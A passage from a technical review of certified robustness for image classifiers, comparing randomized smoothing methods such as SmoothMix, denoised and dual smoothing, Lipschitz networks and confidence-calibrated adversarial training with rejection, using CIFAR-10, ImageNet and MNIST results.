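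The extra radius is a real gain for the inputs with the largest radii, since their predictions provably hold over a longer distance. Sun and colleagues point out that this gain is not necessarily easy to get, because the last few wrong votes may be the hardest to correct. But they object to using the mean distance to summarise how robust a classifier is across all its inputs.

They make the point most sharply with a classifier that ignores the image and always answers with the most common class. Its votes are unanimous, so its certified radius depends only on the number of noisy copies N and the permitted chance of error α:

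R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

This radius grows without limit as N increases. With K equally common classes, the classifier is right on 1/K of the images, so its ACR is R/K, which also grows without limit.

But the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the usual 100,000 copies would give this classifier an ACR of 0.19. It would need about 5 × 10²⁹ copies to reach the 0.562 that Sun and colleagues measured for noise training. The theorem therefore doesn't affect ten-class comparisons in practice.

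With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary budgets. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the true class 90% of the votes on every image, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant answer | ACR, 90% of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. Its ACR is 1.9 at 100,000 copies, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28 however many copies are used. This is despite the constant classifier getting half the images wrong and the other getting them all right.

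### Measuring SmoothMix against a stronger baseline

Sun and colleagues re-evaluated SmoothMix and several other methods on CIFAR-10. They trained their noise-only baseline on four noisy copies of each image, which is standard for the newer methods, and it did better than the baseline that Jeong and colleagues had used. These are the results at σ = 0.5:

| Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
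|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |

SmoothMix's clean accuracy is 8.1 points lower, about twice the gap in the original experiments, but it certifies 1,700 more of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.5. The two certified-accuracy curves cross at a radius of about 0.35, where the true class needs 76% of the votes for an image to be certified.

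The loss is visible in the distribution of votes. SmoothMix and similar methods produce more images with nearly all their votes correct than noise training does, but also more with nearly all their votes wrong. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They compared whole distributions rather than following individual images, so some images may have moved against the trend. Still, a classifier that consistently fails on particular inputs can do harm that an average does not reveal. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces.

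They also measured how strongly easy and hard images influence the weights of trained networks, dividing the average gradient size for easy images by the average for hard images. The ratio was 0.45 for noise training, 0.99 for SmoothMix and 4.28 for CAT-RS, the confidence-aware method of Jeong, Kim and Shin, which applies different losses to easy and hard images.

Ordinary cross-entropy should produce a ratio below 1, because its gradient shrinks as an image becomes easier. SmoothMix removes this emphasis on hard images, and CAT-RS reverses it. The ratios don't measure the direction of the gradients, though. A large gradient on a hard image may even reinforce a mistake, as SmoothMix's soft target does when the network's average prediction is already wrong. The ratios also don't track the ACR closely. SmoothAdv has a ratio of 1.00 and an ACR of 0.68, while consistency regularisation has a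 lower ratio, 0.78, and a higher ACR, 0.72. The ratios are evidence of a change in emphasis during training, but they can't establish how much of SmoothMix's gain comes from it.

### Training on easy images on purpose

If the ACR mostly rewards easy images, a method that concentrates on them should do well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to noise training:

- After 70 of the 150 passes through the data (at σ = 0.5), they discarded every training image on which the network classified fewer than 40% of noisy copies correctly. This removed about a fifth of the images.
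- Every ten passes, they estimated each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and showed the network images with larger radii more often.
- When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they changed the direction of the noise, while keeping its length, to look for a copy that it got wrong.

The changes had quite different effects at σ = 0.5:

| Changes to noise training | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
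|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and resample | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Search for harder noise | 0.701 | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

All three together reached an ACR of 0.760, above SmoothMix's 0.738 and about level with CAT-RS's 0.757. The average over three training runs was 0.759. At σ = 1.0, the combination beat CAT-RS more clearly, by 0.844 to 0.815. At each noise level on ImageNet, a version without the resampling step achieved between 85% and 97% of the best method's gain over noise training.

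So a method can match years of progress in ACR while ignoring a fifth of the training set. This doesn't prove that SmoothMix works the same way, since two methods can reach the same average for different reasons.

Discarding and resampling ignores hard images in the second half of training, yet the first row of the table shows that it left clean accuracy within 0.2 points of the stronger baseline and raised certified accuracy at every radius listed. Clean accuracy fell only when the search for harder noise was switched on. SmoothMix and SmoothAdv also use an adversarial search, so the search may account for more of their losses on hard images than any preference for easy ones. This reading is tentative, because consistency regularisation loses 4.6 points of clean accuracy without such a search.

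### When the trade is worth making

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field "has indeed made progress" and that existing methods raise certified accuracy at large radii. For a fixed certification procedure, they recommend choosing a radius first and then comparing the best classifier that each method can produce for it, at whatever noise level suits it. Applied to their own measurements, with σ chosen from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, this comparison favours SmoothMix:

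| Best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% | 13.6% |

SmoothMix falls behind only on clean accuracy and at radii below about 0.2. No single noise level gives every figure in a row, but a user who knows which radius matters can choose the noise level that gives the figure for that radius. Much of SmoothMix's disadvantage at σ = 0.5 therefore affects users who chose more noise than they needed.

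Some users need a large radius. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.75 covers every change of up to 8/255 per entry, the usual L-infinity limit. The best SmoothMix classifier certifies 20.8% of the test images at that radius, compared with 9.2% for the best noise-trained one. If an attacker can make changes that large, the loss of clean accuracy may be acceptable.

Such certificates require many noisy copies of each image. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 1.5 takes at least 5,100 copies, even if their votes are unanimous. Sun and colleagues consider a budget of 100 copies for small devices, with a 1% chance of error. With 100 copies, no image could get a radius above 0.85 at σ = 0.5, so SmoothMix's advantage at larger radii would disappear.

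Because budgets vary, they propose publishing the whole distribution of vote shares, so that anyone can calculate the certified accuracy for a given budget. By this standard, one classifier beats another only if, at every threshold from 50% upwards, more of its images have a vote share above that threshold. Neither noise training nor SmoothMix beats the other this way. CAT-RS does beat SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, so it has been a better option for this kind of training since 2022.

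### Removing the noise before classifying

Most of the recent gains come from denoised smoothing, which places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead of training one network to recognise objects through heavy noise. The certificate stays valid because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one made of two networks. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they already include a trained noise predictor.

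For noise σε added to an image x, the diffusion model predicts ε̂, and subtracting the prediction in a single step gives

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the predicted noise stays in the image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised CIFAR-10 images drift farther from the originals as σ increases, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They adjust the noise to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

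They compared the outcome with published figures for earlier methods. The classifier is a 110-layer ResNet throughout, the same type that Jeong and colleagues used:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 67.9% | 57.9% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
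| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on adjusted noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The denoiser alone does worse than SmoothMix at all four radii. The advantage appears only after fine-tuning and is largest at a radius of 1.0, at 9.4 points. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to trust the lead at 1.0 but not the one at 0.25. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which puts their method at a slight disadvantage.

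On MNIST, SmoothMix is still among the best methods at small radii. It certifies 98.2% of digits at a radius of 0.5, compared with 94.6% for the best denoised classifier. The two are level at 1.0, and at 1.25 the denoised classifier certifies more, 92.0% compared with 88.3%.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Every classifier described so far uses one noise level, σ, for all images, which forces a choice between small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose σ for each image. The standard proof no longer applies, because an attacker who alters the image may also alter σ.

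Dual smoothing solves this by certifying the choice of σ as well. The network that picks σ is itself a smoothed classifier, whose classes are noise levels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose it picks 0.5 with a certified radius of 1.2, and the image classifier then predicts "cat" at σ = 0.5 with a certified radius of 0.9. Neither the noise level nor the class can change within a distance of 0.9, so the combined certified radius is the smaller of the two. The two error probabilities are added together. Sun, Mao and Vechev also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

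The second vote takes time. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

The table below compares dual smoothing with a diffusion denoiser to other methods on ImageNet. The SmoothMix figures come from Sun and colleagues' critique of ACR. Each row with a fixed σ uses the better result from σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 at each radius.

| Method on ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
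|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix, fixed σ | 50.0% | 43.4% | 37.8% | 26.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fixed σ | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, adjusted noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row comes from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 ImageNet images, so its standard errors are 4 to 5 points. The networks also differ greatly. SmoothMix used a ResNet-50, while the denoised classifiers in the table use a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a large pretrained classifier. Part of their lead must come from size and pretraining, and nobody in these experiments trained networks that large with SmoothMix's loss.

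Dual smoothing has lower certified accuracy than the fixed-σ row at all four radii, but it is a single system, while the fixed-σ row combines two classifiers. With 10,000 copies, a denoised classifier at σ = 0.5 certifies no inputs at a radius of 2.0. Dual smoothing certifies 17.0% at that radius, with almost the same clean accuracy (74.0% compared with 74.4%).

SmoothMix still performs well at large radii. On ImageNet it beats dual smoothing at 1.5 and 2.0, although the smaller number of noisy copies explains some of the difference at 1.5. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 certifies 32.1% of images at a radius of 1.25 and dual smoothing certifies 17.8%. Sun, Mao and Vechev themselves used a noise-trained network as their specialist for σ = 1.0. They chose the one trained deliberately on easy images, which they describe as the best available at large radii. Methods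 that train the base network for robustness, as SmoothMix does, are therefore still useful alongside denoisers.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, where they set the strength and average of the noise separately for each pixel. They report a certified accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, compared with 37% for SmoothMix. For this result, a network computes the noise settings from the clean image, and the proof keeps those settings fixed while the image changes. A deployed classifier receives only the altered image and would compute different settings from it. In the extreme case, the noise average could write the predicted class into the picture, and no small change to the rest of the image would then matter. Hong and colleagues argue that certification is always about a specific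 clean input, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover a classifier that computes its noise settings from an attacked image. Their version with one noise pattern for the whole dataset avoids the problem, but by their own account it improves certified radii only modestly.

### Certificates without random noise

Some networks can be certified without voting. Their designers limit how much each layer can amplify a change, so that the whole network has a known Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a change can grow between input and output. If the top score leads the next one by a margin M, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of M/(√2·L) of the input. With L = 1, a lead of 0.6 guarantees a radius of 0.42. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this guarantee is certain and takes only one pass through the network, whereas smoothing needs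 thousands of passes and leaves a small chance of error.

These networks have improved quickly at small radii. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 with additional generated images and reached a clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with SmoothMix's 77.1% at σ = 0.25. It certified 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, while SmoothMix certified slightly more, 56.8%, at the larger radius of 0.5. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt's largest network, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of images, about half of SmoothMix's 43.4%.

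Smoothing is also becoming faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast as the standard procedure.

Hedayatnia et al. and Hong et al. both use SmoothMix as a baseline, but neither builds on its loss. Sun, Mao and Vechev trained the network that picks σ with consistency regularisation because it was the fastest of the competitive robust training methods.

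### What a larger certificate does for security

A larger certified radius protects a system only if the certificate covers the attacks the system will face. An L2 certificate of radius r covers L-infinity changes of up to r/√n on an image with n entries. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5 just covers the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 entries, so a radius of 1.0 covers only 0.0026 per entry, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also move it far outside any such radius.

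Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input. Adversarial examples can have certificates too. Publishing certificates may even help attackers, who can skip searching within the certified distance of an image. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

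Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations careless about other defences, which they call security theatre. They support this prediction about people's behaviour by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. The technical limitation doesn't depend on it. According to Brau and colleagues, no current approach comes close to certifying that a model's prediction is correct.

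This limitation makes it more important to know how SmoothMix classifies the hard images. Certified accuracy and ACR count only correct predictions, which requires knowing the labels. A user sees a class and a radius, and needs to know how often a prediction with a large radius is wrong. SmoothMix leaves more test images with almost no votes for the true class. The classifier will usually abstain on these images if the votes are spread over several classes, but if most go to one wrong class, the user receives a confident wrong prediction with a large radius. Neither certified accuracy nor ACR measures how often that happens.

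## How does confidence-calibrated adversarial training tie confidence to distance, and does it hold up?

A classifier that can decline to answer does not have to classify an altered image correctly, as long as its confidence is low. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, lowers the target confidence as the altered image gets further from the original, so that a confidence threshold can filter out the attack. In its first tests, CCAT resisted types of attack that were not used in training. Stronger searches for adversarial examples have since removed most of that advantage on small colour images, but much of it remains on handwritten digits.

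### A target that fades with distance

CCAT splits each training batch in half. The network trains on one half using clean images and their true labels. For each image x with true class y in the other half, training takes three steps.

1. Search within an L-infinity distance ε of x for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability:

   maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the largest F_k(x + δ) among the classes k ≠ y

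2. Turn the length of that change into a weight:

   λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

3. Train on x + δ with the cross-entropy against the target

   λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (uniform prediction)

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the input change that most reduces the true class's probability. That change may split the probability among several wrong classes, in which case a confidence threshold would already reject the input. CCAT therefore searches for the change that gives any single wrong class the highest probability.

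The weight λ is 1 at the clean image and 0 at distance ε. Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, which makes it fall very steeply. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Distance as a share of ε | λ | Target for true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
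| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On CIFAR-10, ε is 0.03, and one step on an image file's 256-level brightness scale is about 0.004. If the search ends one step from the clean image, the target for the true class has already fallen to 0.32.

SmoothMix's targets always give the true class a much higher probability than any other class, but CCAT's target at distance ε gives every class the same probability. Suppose that at this distance the network gives one wrong class 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The gradient is then +0.85 on the wrong class's logit and −0.094 on each of the others, including the true class. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence in the wrong class without favouring the true class over the other eight.

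A CCAT network has almost no robustness unless it can reject low-confidence inputs. Without rejection, Stutz and colleagues found misclassified inputs within ε of 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 61.3% for adversarial training.

Like adversarial training, CCAT sets no target beyond ε. The hope is that a network that makes uniform predictions near the edge of the ε-ball will also make them farther out, because nothing pushes it to become confident in any particular class.

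### Declining to answer

Stutz and colleagues choose the confidence threshold for rejecting inputs using 1,000 held-out clean images and no adversarial examples. They set it so that the classifier still accepts 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the threshold for CCAT is a softmax confidence of about 0.6.

Robust error normally means the share of test images for which an attacker can find a mistake within ε. With a reject option, it becomes

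(images with an accepted mistake within ε) / (images with any accepted prediction within ε)

Suppose the classifier rejects 20 of 1,000 images, along with every altered version of them. If it accepts and misclassifies at least one nearby version of 294 others, the robust error is 294/980, or 30%. Rejecting an altered image does not raise this error, even if the change is tiny.

A threshold hardly helps adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered their robust error under the confidence-raising search only from 61.3% to 60.9%, because they assign about as much confidence to their mistakes as to their correct answers. Under the same search, CCAT's robust error was 95.0% without a threshold and 63.0% with one.

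### Two points that adversarial training cannot tell apart

Stutz and colleagues argue that CCAT should also reduce clean accuracy less, and they prove this for a problem with only two inputs, 0 and ε. Input 0 always belongs to class 2 and input ε to class 1, so a perfect classifier exists. Suppose 70% of the data lie at 0.

The two inputs are within ε of each other, so adversarial training trains the model to predict class 2 at both points when it draws the first input and class 1 at both when it draws the second. The loss is lowest when the model makes the same prediction everywhere, with 70% probability on class 2. The model then misclassifies every input at ε, which gives an error rate of 30%. Using clean images for half of each batch leads to the same solution.

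With CCAT, the conflicting label carries no weight, because λ is zero at distance ε. The other input contributes only a uniform target. At 0, the best probability for class 2 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. At ε, the best probability for class 1 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Both predictions are correct. If p is the share of data at 0, this works whenever

λ(ε) < min{ p/(1 − p), (1 − p)/p }

For p = 0.7 the limit is 0.43, and CCAT's λ(ε) of zero meets the condition for any mixture of the two inputs.

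This example shows that CCAT is accurate but not that it is robust, although Stutz and colleagues conclude both. An attacker who moves the input from 0 to ε gets the answer "class 1" with 65% confidence. A threshold above 65% would block the attack, but it would also reject every clean input at ε. No classifier can classify both points correctly and also resist changes of size ε.

The example also assumes that inputs from different classes lie within ε of each other. Images of different MNIST digits are usually much farther apart than the ε of 0.3 used for that dataset, so this conflict can't explain differences in accuracy on MNIST.

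### The 2020 results

Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image classifier, on L-infinity changes only. They then attacked it with changes measured by other norms, including L1, which adds up the absolute changes to all entries, and L0, which counts the changed pixels. In another test, the attacker could rewrite a border two or three pixels wide. For each test image, they kept the most confident mistake that any attack found.

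The table gives robust error after rejection, in per cent, for CCAT and for adversarial training on half-clean batches (AT).

| Attack | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| L2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| L1 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
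| L0 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| Border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 0.2 |

Against the attack used in training, CCAT did better on SVHN and somewhat worse on the other two datasets. Against the unfamiliar attacks, it did better in every case, often by a very wide margin. CCAT also rejected every random-noise image that the attacker had altered to raise confidence, while the AT networks accepted between 75% and 100% of them.

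CCAT also lost less clean accuracy than adversarial training. Before rejection, its error on unmodified CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, against 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. After rejection, CCAT's error was 6.7% in the main results, below the ordinary network's 7.4%, but 8.7% in an ablation with the same setting. CCAT therefore comes close to ordinary accuracy, but the evidence that it does better is weak.

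These results seem to come from the new targets, and the new search does little on its own. When Stutz and colleagues combined CCAT's search with ordinary labels, robust error on CIFAR-10 was 61.5%, against 60.9% for standard adversarial training. Raising the steepness ρ from 1 to 10 also helped, cutting CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 from 72.4% to 63.0% under the same search.

### Flat predictions are hard to search

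Where all ten logits stay nearly equal, the differences between them barely change with the input, so the gradient gives an attacker little indication of where a confident mistake might be. CCAT creates such flat regions around every training image. A gradient-based search that starts in one may stop there, even if the network is confidently wrong a little farther on. Gradient masking occurs when a defence looks robust because it makes the search fail, although the mistakes are still there.

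Stutz and colleagues knew that CCAT was hard to test and designed their attacks accordingly. Their measurements on SVHN show how much the result depends on the effort:

| Search for accepted mistakes | Robust error, AT | Robust error, CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the clean image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from random points | 51.8% | 5.2% |
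| All attacks combined | 56.0% | 39.1% |

A tester who used 40 steps, as in training, would have put CCAT's robust error at about a tenth of the final figure. For adversarial training, one long run finds nearly all the mistakes that all the runs together find. For CCAT, the best single run found accepted mistakes for 23.6% of images and the second-best for only 13.7%, yet all the runs together reached 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that CCAT is harder to "crack", but separate runs kept finding different mistakes, so there are probably more that none of them found.

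CCAT's L2 results confirm that the attacks missed many adversarial examples. Changing each entry of an SVHN or CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.03 gives a change with an L2 norm of at most 1.66, and the L2 attack allowed norms up to 2. The L2 attack could therefore have used every altered image available to the L-infinity attack, so CCAT's true L2 error can't be much lower than its L-infinity error. But the measured L2 error was lower by 10 points on SVHN and 16 points on CIFAR-10. Even after allowing for images that rejection removes from the error formula, the true L2 errors must be at least about 37% and 61%, whereas the table reports 29.0% and 52.2%. Adversarial training, with errors of 98% or more, may still be worse, but the gap is smaller than the table shows.

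### Stronger searches

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. They measured accuracy on accepted images, with a threshold that keeps 95% of correctly classified ones. Under a standard gradient attack within 8/255, CCAT reached 51.7%. When the attack aimed at each wrong class in turn, accuracy fell to 34.2%. The same change of attack cost TRADES only four points, from 57.6% to 53.7%. (TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between clean and adversarial predictions.)

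In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues retrained CCAT with its original settings and attacked it with a similar search, which tries the wrong classes separately under several settings and keeps the most confident mistake. They report robustness with detection, the share of images that the classifier accepts and gets right when clean, and never accepts and gets wrong when altered. In the table, "larger" means an L-infinity limit above the one used in training (16/255 instead of 8/255 for the colour images, and 0.4 instead of 0.3 for MNIST). The last column shows results for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold, under the strongest attacks in the study.

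| Dataset and limit | CCAT, 2020 search | CCAT, stronger search | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, as in training | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| SVHN, as in training | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, larger | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| MNIST, as in training | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, larger | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |

On the two colour datasets, CCAT appeared far more robust than adversarial training to larger changes under the older search, but it is slightly less robust under the stronger one. Adding a standard collection of attacks lowered the SVHN figure further, to 5.5%. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2020 robust errors, which use a different formula and a stricter threshold, but both searches in the table attacked CCAT networks under the same rules.

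The central claim holds on MNIST, where low confidence seems to extend beyond the training distance, as Stutz and colleagues hoped. CCAT still resists changes of 0.4 on three quarters of the digits, while adversarial training fails on all of them.

Chen and colleagues tested only L-infinity changes, but changes of up to 8/255 per entry also lie within an L2 distance of 2. By their measure, CCAT's robustness to L2 changes of up to 2 therefore can't exceed 27.7% on CIFAR-10 or 45.3% on SVHN.

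CCAT's results on ordinary image damage have held up better. Pang and colleagues compared rejection methods on ten types of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression. On all ten, CCAT was more accurate on the images it accepted than any method not built on it. In fog, for example, it reached 76.3%, while the best of the others reached 63.6%. This test doesn't involve searching for adversarial examples, so gradient masking can't have inflated the result. Some of the lead reflects CCAT's higher accuracy on clean images, which was 92.4% after rejection, compared with 86.5% for adversarial training.

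### The cost of refusing

An attacker who can't make the classifier give a wrong answer may still be able to make it reject the input. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, Chen and colleagues found a change of no more than 0.02 per pixel that made CCAT reject the image. The loss encourages this, because with ε = 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the target for the true class to 0.55. They give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in.

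Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, measured how many correct answers CCAT rejects. They altered MNIST digits by up to 0.05 per pixel to fool a separate network, then gave them to CCAT. With no threshold, CCAT classified 91.2% of them correctly, but with a threshold of 0.3 it rejected them all. It accepted no mistakes even when the per-pixel limit rose to 0.3, but this is weak evidence about the worst case, because Stutz and colleagues had used much more thorough attacks and found accepted mistakes for 7.4% of digits at that limit.

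As an alternative, Fentham and colleagues trained 16 networks, each of which predicts whether an image belongs to a particular group containing about half the classes. Their outputs form a 16-bit string, and each class has its own code. If the string differs from a class's code in at most three places, the system returns that class. Otherwise it rejects the image. On the digits altered by up to 0.05, it got 97.6% right, rejected 0.8% and got 1.6% wrong, but at a limit of 0.3 it got 87.1% wrong. A user would prefer this system if they can tolerate a few mistakes under weak attacks, but CCAT if they can't tolerate any under strong attacks.

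Chen and colleagues measure rejections and mistakes on one scale, an approach they call stratified rejection. Rejecting an input at distance r from the clean image incurs a loss c(r), which is 1 at the clean image and never rises with distance. For example, c(r) can be 1 up to some small distance and 0 beyond it, or it can decline gradually as (1 − r/ε)^t, which has the same form as CCAT's λ. For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss, either an accepted mistake with a loss of 1 or a rejection with a loss of c(r). The total robust loss is the average of these losses over the test images.

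If only the rejection of clean images is penalised, CCAT's total loss on CIFAR-10 within the training limit is 0.723. If rejecting images perturbed by up to 5% of ε also carries a penalty of 1, the loss rises to 1.000, the maximum. For adversarial training with a confidence threshold, it rises only from 0.500 to 0.501. Perturbations this small change pixels by less than half a brightness step, so an ordinary image file couldn't store them. But CCAT's target confidence keeps falling at distances that a file can store, so the problem is unlikely to disappear in practice.

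### Other grounds for rejection

Chen and colleagues propose rejecting images that lie close to a border between classes, however confident the network's prediction is. Their method uses an adversarially trained network and searches a small neighbourhood around each incoming image for a point that the network assigns to a different class. If it finds one, it rejects the image.

Suppose a clean image is 0.75ε from the nearest border and the method rejects everything within 0.25ε of a border. A change of less than 0.5ε leaves the image more than 0.25ε from the border, so the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly. To produce an accepted mistake, the attacker has to cross the border and go another 0.25ε beyond it, which takes a change of at least ε. An image changed by between 0.5ε and ε is therefore either labelled correctly or rejected.

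On CIFAR-10, this method's robustness with detection was 56.7% within the training limit and 17.1% within the larger one, about twice CCAT's figures. Its total loss stayed at 0.433 when rejections within the first tenth of ε carried the full penalty. However, the method needs a ten-step search for every prediction. Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own method, including attacks on the neighbourhood search itself, but CCAT's history is a reason to want an independent test.

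Pang and colleagues still reject inputs by confidence but try to correct it. They object that CCAT builds its targets around the true class, whereas rejection uses the largest probability, whichever class it belongs to. The objection is only partly fair, because a uniform target constrains the probability of every class. It does apply where training has failed to reach the target, and those failures produce the wrong predictions that are not rejected.

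They start from the idea that rejection would be easy if the probability a classifier gives to the true class were known. When the classifier's confidence in its prediction is above one half, the true class has a probability above one half if the prediction is right, and below one half if it is wrong, because the wrong class has taken more than half. In their test, rejecting by this probability raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy on accepted adversarial examples to 88.8%, compared with 57.2% using ordinary confidence.

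A deployed classifier doesn't know the true class, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to output a correction factor A between 0 and 1:

rectified confidence = confidence × A

The ideal A is the true class's probability divided by the confidence. If the network gives "dog" 0.90 and the true class "cat" 0.04, the ideal A is 0.044 and the rectified confidence is 0.04, so the system rejects the image. Even if A is off by up to ξ/2, the rectified confidence is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every wrong one, provided the ordinary confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). For ξ = 0.5, A can be off by up to 0.25 if the ordinary confidence exceeds 0.67.

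The guarantee holds only where A is accurate, and an attacker can look for images where it isn't. Checking A on a new image requires knowing the image's label. The measured gains are also small. Rectified confidence raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy on accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2% under the standard attack within 8/255. It raised CCAT's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.5% under the attack that tries each wrong class. Pang and colleagues mention a likely reason, Florian Tramèr's argument that learning to reject adversarial examples robustly is nearly as hard as learning to classify them.

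Recent evaluations have found similar results. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods under common conditions and scored how well their uncertainty separates mistakes from correct answers. Robust accuracy does not measure this, and several methods that classified more attacked images correctly did worse at it, which makes a threshold on their uncertainty less useful.

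Sournac and colleagues' own method changes the network's outputs. For each class, the network produces an amount of evidence, zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. With ten classes, evidence of 90 for one class and none for the rest gives that class a probability of 91/100, or 0.91, while no evidence at all gives a uniform prediction. Training fits the clean labels and penalises the largest change in these outputs that a search can find within ε. The method sets no uniform target close to every image, so the classifier can still accept small changes that leave the class intact. Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods.

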